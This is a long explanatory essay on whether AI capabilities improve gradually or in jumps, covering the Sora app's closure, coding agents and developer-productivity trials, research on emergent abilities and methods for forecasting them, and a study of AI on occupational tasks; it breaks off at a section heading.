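On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Sora app. It said it was moving computing power to other work and that the Sora team would focus on world simulation and robotics. Disney's plan to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company also ended. The app had problems besides its falling numbers. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026) describes how deepfakes of celebrities and historical figures filled it soon after launch, despite OpenAI's rules. Engadget's *OpenAI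 is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) links the closure to a wider change in the company's strategy.

The video model did not get worse between November and February. People seem to have downloaded the Sora app out of curiosity, and many had little reason to return once they had seen themselves in a few videos. ChatGPT's image generator also owed much of its early popularity to a joke that people shared, but it was part of a product people already used for other things, while the Sora app had only AI videos to attract them.

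Early download figures would have badly misled a forecaster. Nelson's comparison of image launches counted downloads in the first 28 days. For Sora, that window would have closed in late October 2025, before monthly downloads peaked and five months before OpenAI abandoned the app.

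## Coding agents and game-making, November 2025 to October 2026

Coding agents started slowly and then came into daily use, almost the opposite of the Sora app's history. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Willison did not find it reliable enough for everyday work until November, when Anthropic gave it a new model.

### What a coding agent does

A chatbot can write code, but the user has to copy it into the right file, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff copying short snippets from early chatbots into text editors between 2023 and 2025. After that, agents began to write and edit whole files.

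A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, called the harness, that carries out the model's commands. The user states a goal, and the model issues a command, such as to search the files, edit one or run the code. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. If the code crashes, the harness sends the error message to the model, and the user may never see it.

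People who cannot program can make software by describing what they want, trying the result, and describing what is wrong with it. Programmers sometimes work this way too, and they call it vibe coding when they never look at the code. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison, during a drive in the autumn of 2026, asked Claude for a game about appreciating the differences between two trees. That one request produced a charming spot-the-difference game, and he didn't need Claude Code to make it. But someone who can't read code can judge only what shows on the screen, so they can tell when a game is dull but could easily miss a security hole.

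### November 2025

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) calls it the first model with which Claude Code's default result was "generally the right thing". Before that, Willison had to correct the agent so often that it didn't clearly save time. He found that GPT-5.1, released the same month, brought a similar improvement to Codex, OpenAI's agent.

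In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), Willison describes both November models as incremental improvements that happened to cross an "invisible line". One of his long-running tests supports this view. He asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and both models still drew terrible bicycles.

The timing of the releases may have made the change look sharper than it was. The models arrived just before the December holidays, when many programmers had time to experiment, and by January those programmers were ready to use agents for real work. Karpathy dated the change to December. In January Willison credited GPT-5.2, but he now credits GPT-5.1, which shifts his date slightly. He recognized how much Opus 4.5 mattered only in hindsight. A year later he was getting an enormous amount done with Claude Fable 5.2 but still could not decide whether it was another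 turning point or just a better model.

### Minutes per task

A small gain in reliability can change whether an agent is worth using, because the user has to check its work and fix its mistakes. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task alone. With an agent, writing the request takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 20. If the result is wrong, the programmer spends 15 minutes trying to rescue it, gives up, and does the task by hand, so a failure costs another 75 minutes. If the agent is right with probability p, the average time is:

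5 + 20 + 75 × (1 − p)

The agent saves time only if its reliability is above about 53%. A programmer who always chose the faster method would use it for none of these tasks at 50% reliability and for all of them at 55%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the switch would be less abrupt, but it could happen while the agent's reliability rose at a steady rate.

People also tend to check less as they come to trust an agent, which adds to the savings. The minutes below are invented.

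| Results that are right | Request | Checking | Correcting, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| 80% | 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The agent wastes ten minutes per task at a 40% success rate but saves more than 45 minutes at 95%. Even at 95%, one result in twenty is wrong, and a five-minute check may not catch the error.

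Peak ability matters much less than reliability. An agent that can do a ten-hour job only one time in ten could make a spectacular demonstration, but on average it wouldn't save its user any time. If the request takes 10 minutes, the check takes 60, and the user does the job alone whenever the agent fails, the average time is 10 + 60 + 0.9 × 600 = 610 minutes, slightly longer than doing the job without the agent.

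The break-even point is far lower for someone who can't program, because the alternative might be months of study. It is also lower when mistakes do little harm and are easy to find, as in a small game.

### Models that pursue a goal

Willison's second turning point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. He uses the term "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and provides the necessary tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in the Safari browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and a small server to record the browser's activity. In November he gave two later models of this class access to five microphones in a room full of boxes where something kept beeping, and they located the source to within about 40 centimetres.

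Access to these models changed much more abruptly than their abilities. Anthropic had announced the closely related Mythos Preview in April but restricted it to selected partners. Fable 5, which refused security work, was available for three days in June before US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it. It returned on 1 July. Anyone who read the April announcement knew that a much stronger model existed, but could hardly have predicted when the public would be able to use it.

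### A forecast that failed within weeks

The third turning point concerned games. In early August, Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist. It had 3D graphics and looked like a game, but it played very badly. Two days later he published a much better version by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though the game became dull after about 90 seconds. Willison concluded that making a game fun still took a person, and on 25 September he cited this to reassure a conference audience that people still had a role.

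Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before the talk. Willison later gave it a strategy game he had been making and wrote, "This game isn't fun enough yet. Make it a LOT more fun." The model spent 12 hours playtesting the game, adding features and rebalancing it, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. He published his account on 20 October, less than four weeks after the talk.

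The talk contained no date or probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But it shows how quickly a judgement based on last month's models can become outdated. Willison had tested two strong models in August, and by the time he spoke, a third that would change his mind was already on sale. He would have caught the error with an "impossibility list" of the kind Mollick recommends only if he had rerun it within three days of the release.

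It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new model, because Opus 5.5 also had a blunt instruction and 12 hours of computing time. A fair test would give the August models the same game, instruction and computing time. Playtesting probably mattered a great deal, because it let the agent find faults that Willison would otherwise have had to find by playing.

The evidence that the games are fun is also limited, and it comes from enthusiasts judging their own projects. Willison enjoyed four games he had vibe coded, and people he met at technology gatherings reported similar experiences. He has not made an exhaustive comparison, but he thought GPT-6 Astra was worse than Opus 5.5 at making games fun and expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of 2026.

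Other forecasts made that year were also too cautious. Willison now calls his January predictions about language models "pretty unambitious". One was that their ability to write good code would become undeniable, and by September he thought it had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that her 14 January forecasts about software engineering already felt much too conservative by early March. She revised her view after METR's estimate of the longest software task a leading model could handle more than doubled.

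### What developers believed and what the clock showed

METR also ran the best-known test of whether AI makes programmers faster, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

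The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Low reliability seems to have been one cause of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the agent's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour on a problem before discarding everything the AI had written. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of developers' time, however, so it can't explain the whole slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting and doing nothing. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that an agent had less to offer.

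The trial also found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects. But they left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Becker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that developers might soon see a significant speed-up if progress continued.

This result is a reason to be wary of Willison's impressions, since experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. Still, his view that the early agents did not clearly save time agrees with the trial much better than the developers' own view did. Testing his statement that working with Opus 4.5 was "clearly faster" would require a measurement from after November 2025.

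### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

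The intervals for the first trial and for the returning developers barely overlap, so something had probably changed. But METR itself considers the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change (METR 2026). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without it, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

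These problems probably make the measured benefit too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and people, using deliberately high values, and estimated a speed-up of 20%. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

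Neither experiment can show a jump in November. Each produced a single average, the first for early 2025 and the second for late 2025, and either steady improvement or one good release could have led to those two results. The developers' refusal to work without AI may be the best sign in the data that agents had become useful to them. But it is evidence of what they preferred, and the first experiment showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

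Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on respondents' memory. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

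A newer study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers a single task and doesn't show whether either group would have beaten people working without AI. It also compares only two models, so it can't show whether the improvement between them was unusually large, but repeating it with every major release could.

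### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on what its agents complete without help, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of research tasks completed this way rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

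These figures come closer to measuring reliability than the METR experiments do, because a task that needs no help also needs no correcting. But they don't show when the improvement happened. Monthly figures would show whether the doubling over seven months was a steady gain of about three percentage points a month or a jump when a new model arrived in the summer.

OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they asked the agents to do. Between August and October, success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a quarter of all tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, the overall success rate would be 38.5%. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The overall rate could also understate improvement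 if researchers gave better agents harder work.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. The Rundown AI notes that an earlier OpenAI report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A task counted as a success could therefore still take up much of a researcher's time.

A demanding employer may not think the models have crossed any threshold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. That same November, Willison wrote that Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe.

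## Experiments on whether abilities appear abruptly

Willison explained the sudden usefulness of coding agents by saying that models improved in small steps until they crossed an invisible line. Users can't easily test that idea because they see only the models that companies release. Researchers can train models of different sizes, or save copies of one model as it trains, and measure what changes. Most of the models in these experiments are old or tiny, but the experiments can separate possible explanations in a way that observing a product launch can't.

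### The claim and the reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the full list of such abilities at 137.

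Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without the suggested design change. It was trained with about eight times as much computing power.

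Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped abruptly as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by how many corrections each one needed, the scores improved smoothly with size. They also tested the models on many more problems and found that even the smallest did better than chance. The original tests had too few problems to detect such low success rates.

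"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question is right. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests used those measures. The paper's arithmetic experiment is better evidence that the choice of measure can make abilities seem to appear abruptly, because it scored the same answers in different ways.

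Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made an ability look emergent. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photos, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photos with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A designer who accepts or rejects each generated picture is also using a pass-or-fail measure.

### When every part has to be right

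The effect of all-or-nothing scoring is easy to derive. Suppose a task has k parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, and each further part multiplies the result by p again. The chance of getting the whole task right is therefore:

success = pᵏ

| Chance that one part is right | Five parts | Ten parts | Twenty parts |
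|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a task with ten parts, raising p, the chance of getting each part right, from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate more than fivefold, from 11% to 60%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong parts falls steadily from 2 to 0.5. Improvement therefore looks more gradual when measured by mistakes than by finished tasks.

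The slope of the curve is k × pᵏ⁻¹, so the same gain in p raises the success rate more as p gets closer to 1. In a ten-part task, raising p by one percentage point adds about 1.3 points to the success rate when p is 0.80 and about 6.3 points when it is 0.95. When p is low, progress has almost no visible effect on the score. If p is 0.5, the model completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts and has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

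Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If mistakes tend to occur together, the curve is less steep. If all ten parts always succeed or fail together, success on the whole task rises only from 80% to 95%. Real tasks fall between this extreme and full independence, so the formula probably overstates many jumps.

A good reply to the mirage argument is that users often need the whole task done correctly. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, even if the other digits are right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds like this, and they did not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

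The rescoring therefore explains why some jumps happen and makes them look more predictable, though they matter just as much to users. If p rises by five points with each release, from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate on a ten-part task rises from 11% to 20%, 35% and then 60%. Anyone who counted the correct parts in each release could have predicted this fast rise. It would look like a single leap only if a user skipped the releases in between or if one release made all the progress.

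### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability small models gave to the correct answer was rising even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because many occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, with no long answer in which small errors could add up.

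Later work supports the idea of a threshold on some tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results for models saved at different points in training. The researchers tested them on two sets of exam-style questions, C-Eval and MMLU, the second of which is multiple-choice and covers 57 subjects. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which also uses probabilities. They also tracked training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

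Snell and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored the models by probability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models, again with continuous measurements. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer's team had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

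### The same recipe with different luck

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a jump can be real and still depend partly on luck. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples.

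At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could usually add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. In a series with one model per size, performance improved smoothly with some random seeds and jumped suddenly with others.

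Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. In any training run, the model either learns the skill or doesn't. If the small and medium models fail and the large one succeeds, the skill appears to need a large model, even though half of all medium models would have learned it.

The scoring did not cause the split. Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's loss on its hardest digit, a continuous measure, and the models still fell into two groups. One change did come abruptly with size. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers at any width tested, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers.

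The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, copies of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups again. Some scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of a version three times as large reached that level.

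This is a modest ability, and retraining part of a model is only a substitute for training many models from scratch, which would take more compute. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how much they vary. If they vary like this, even the developer cannot be certain what the next training run will produce.

### Combining shape, colour and size

Most of these experiments concern text, but *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied compositionality in an image-generating diffusion model that was simple enough for the researchers to watch it learn. Each picture showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small, making eight possible combinations. The researchers trained the model on four of them: a large red circle and three objects that each differed from it in one way.

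The researchers then asked the model for the four combinations it had never seen. Three of these were one change away from the nearest training example, and the small blue triangle was two changes away. The requests were three-digit codes instead of sentences, so the model could not fail by misunderstanding the language. After each epoch, or pass through the training pictures, the model drew 50 images of each combination. Three simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the researchers multiplied these to get a score.

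The model drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but it made most objects red, the most common colour in its training data, until the 10th. It learned to draw new combinations in blue that were closer to its training examples at around the 20th epoch. It suddenly became able to draw a small blue triangle at around the 40th.

When Okawa and colleagues averaged the three probabilities instead of multiplying them, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth. In an invented example, shape and size are each right 95% of the time and colour 10% of the time, so the average is 67% but the product is 9%. If colour then improves to 95%, the average rises to 95% and the product to 86%.

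In this experiment, the jump came mainly from one part, colour, which lagged behind the others. The pᵏ formula assumes that all the parts are equally hard, but when most of them are nearly perfect, the hardest one determines the result. A forecaster would have needed to know that colour was lagging, because the average would have been misleading about how close the model was to success.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for how long it takes to learn a combination. Suppose a task needs n separate skills, the model has probability q of learning each one at every step, and it never forgets them. The chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is:

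(1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

If q is 5%, a model has a 64% chance of having learned a single skill after 20 steps, but only a 1% chance of having learned all ten. The chance of having all ten rises to 62% after 60 steps and 94% after 100. Because the model learns the skills in parallel, the time needed grows more slowly than the number of skills. It takes 53 steps to reach an even chance of having ten skills and 97 steps for a hundred. On this account, a model that has just mastered simple scenes may soon master much more complicated ones.

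The experiment may also explain why some failures persist. When the only small object in the training pictures was a triangle, the model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles, and further training on missing combinations did not solve the problem. Okawa and colleagues also show that, when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to change the background or the lighting instead. The rabbits that kept two ears in Davis's tests may be a similar case.

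A partial test on photos of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties, gave broadly similar results. The model usually learned nearer combinations before more distant ones, though it learned one new combination earlier than expected. Okawa and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to large commercial models. They also measured progress during training, which customers never see. Their account fits the late jump in Alexander's bet, where one wrong detail was enough for a picture to fail, even though each prompt got ten tries, but nobody outside OpenAI has the measurements to confirm it.

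### Predicting from other models' scores

Developers can usually predict a model's loss, which falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and parameters. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved in a simple, predictable way as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, declined, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

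Even a clean trend in one experiment may not appear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used some of the same tests and training texts. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study but did not improve consistently in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a pattern in the scores of 77 public models on eight common tests instead of training their own models. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. One, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

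To predict performance on a new task, they fitted an S-curve to these three numbers:

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃))

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ describe the model, and the other letters are constants that depend on the task. The researchers generally fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curve often showed where performance would start to rise sharply, even when the weaker models were only slightly better than chance. A steep S-curve looks like a sudden jump when it is plotted from five models of very different sizes, but the slope is visible with dozens.

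Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well, but each one used the new model's own scores on common tests. The method can therefore predict from a model's scores whether it will be able to unscramble words, but not when a company will build a model that can.

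### Predicting by extra training

Ruan's method needs some models that can already do the task a little. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case where every available model does no better than chance. Their method uses finetuning, which is extra training on a particular task. They found that a finetuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of its general training than an ordinary one, and that finetuning on more examples makes this happen earlier still.

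The researchers took saved copies of a small open model, OpenLLaMA 3B, and finetuned them on different numbers of examples. For each number, they found the loss at which the copies began to do better than guessing. They then fitted a curve to these points and extended it down to the handful of examples that an ordinary user might put in a prompt. They used the end of the curve to predict the loss at which a model could do the task without finetuning, and checked the prediction against larger OpenLLaMA models that already could.

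Researchers could predict when an ability would start to appear by using models trained with less computing power than the ability required. On MMLU, the ability required 4.3 times as much computing power as those models had used, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it required 3.9 times as much. The ratio was only 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Predictions did not always improve as the models got closer to the ability. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although one made from further away and one made from closer both succeeded.

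A fourfold lead is useful if each new model uses about four times the computing power of the last. If a company increases computing power tenfold, an ability could appear in the next model before this method would have detected it. OpenAI had achieved a 1,000-fold lead, but only for abilities its smaller models already showed.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check, because Meta would have had to build a larger Llama 2 model. The largest existing one, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

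### Predicting from inside a model

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a model would become capable of induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, during a single training run. If "Ada Lovelace" appears on one page and "Ada" on the next, a model capable of induction predicts that "Lovelace" will follow. Earlier research had found that a simpler mechanism, called a previous-token head, forms first. It lets the model track which word came just before each word. Howe used this mechanism as an early sign of induction.

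Howe trained 30 small transformers on an invented language, using the same settings but different random seeds. They learned induction 5,650 to 7,400 steps into training. The models formed the precursor in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run.

A rule based on the model's loss had the same correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A forecasting method can therefore have a high correlation without giving useful warning.

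Howe also tested the rule blind, fixing it publicly before training the new models. For each model, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which it would learn induction. All ten models of a new, wider design learned it inside their windows, as did nine of ten models trained on a different invented language. The original 30 models had learned induction at points spread over 1,750 steps, so the windows were much more precise than a single guess for every model would have been.

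A warning system must also be tested on models that never gain the ability. Howe built models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The precursor never set off a false alarm in these models. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous word helped with ordinary prediction, so the precursor would form whether or not induction could follow. With this language, the precursor set off a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction.

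Howe fixed this by raising an alarm only when the precursor and early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour appeared at the same check. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the same ten models. In ten other models that did learn induction in the trap language, it ranked the models perfectly by when they learned it and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. What the precursor indicated had depended on the training data, and an observer who saw only successful models could easily have missed this.

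The 975-step rule failed when the training settings changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the alarm and the ability became 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear. Howe therefore proposed a new rule, that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it held for all five models in another blind test. The new rule is more general but far less precise, giving a window of 1,350 steps for an alarm at step 5,400.

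Howe acknowledges that this is far from forecasting a leading model's abilities. The experiments covered one ability, and the models in the main tests had only two layers and learned artificial languages. Researchers knew the precursor in advance, whereas they know of none for most of the abilities people worry about. Companies also train a leading model only once, so they can't measure the usual gap across identical runs or measure false alarms on versions that cannot learn the ability.

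### Forecasting from inside and outside a company

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting correct parts | Answers from several successive models | Depends on how fast the parts improve |
| Ruan and colleagues | Public test scores, including the new model's | None about the date |
| Snell and colleagues | Saved copies of a model from during its training, which the forecaster can train further | About 2 to 4 times the computing power |
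| Howe | Measurements inside the model during training, and a known precursor | About 15% of a small training run |

A developer can use all four methods. It can predict the loss of its next model, extrapolate from its current models' scores on tasks they can partly do, and test saved copies during training. It has much less basis for forecasting performance on tasks that none of its models can do.

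Even developers can predict only so much from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that loss follows a regular curve in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after researchers try hundreds of training settings at each size. The curves predicted loss well in models about ten times larger. For models larger than that, small differences between samples grew into large differences between predictions.

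Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but only if they learned from the same data. If a company changes the data, a forecast based on its older models may fail. For example, GPT-4o's image generator, which replaced the separate diffusion model DALL-E 3, learned from text and pictures together, so OpenAI could not have forecast its abilities from DALL-E 3's trend alone.

Outsiders can apply Snell's method to open models if the developers publish copies saved during training. For a closed product such as ChatGPT, outsiders have only its answers and test scores, but they can still learn a lot by counting correct details instead of correct pictures. Anyone who had done this with each new image generator from 2022 onwards could have estimated p and how fast it was rising, even while nearly all the complete scenes were wrong.

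But outsiders would still have had to guess p for the next model, and a small error in p greatly changes the forecast. If they expected p to rise from 0.80 to somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, their forecast for a ten-part picture would range from 20% success, which would frustrate users, to 60%, which may be good enough to use. Once the model exists, the developer can measure the success rate instead of guessing, by generating a few hundred ten-part pictures with the unreleased model and counting how many are right.

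## A test of AI on 6,000 work tasks

Laboratory experiments on small models leave open how AI improves at ordinary jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech lab tested language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work to see which of two patterns progress follows. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves more gradually at a wide range of tasks. The researchers concluded that most progress was a rising tide.

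### Sixty thousand ratings

The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. From its 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 picked 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long with all the information needed. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

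Five language models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers threw out about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times, and collected replacements. In the final 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Answers scoring 4 to 6 count as failures here, although the raters considered them useful after editing.

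### A nearly flat curve

A success–duration curve plots the share of tasks an AI completes acceptably against the time they take a person. For a score of at least 7, Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

If p is the chance of success, the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50% and rises as p rises. Because of the second term, the log-odds falls by 0.27 each time the task gets ten times longer.

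The time in the formula must be in minutes. The median task took 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes. Entering 165 gives a success rate of 60%, the same as the average in the data, while entering 2.75 would give 71%.

For a 10-minute task, the log-odds of success are 0.75, or a 68% chance. The chance falls to 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (nearly 17 hours), so making the 10-minute task a hundred times as long lowers the chance of success by only 13 percentage points.

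The slope and the average success rate both varied by kind of job:

| Kind of job | Usable without edits | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | Not clearly different from zero |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | Not clearly different from zero |

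In 11 of the 22 job groups, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. Some of these groups are small, such as legal work, whose result comes from 600 ratings, or about 120 examples. The high score for repair work covers only tasks with a written part, so it doesn't mean a chatbot can do 69% of a mechanic's job.

### Why the slope matters

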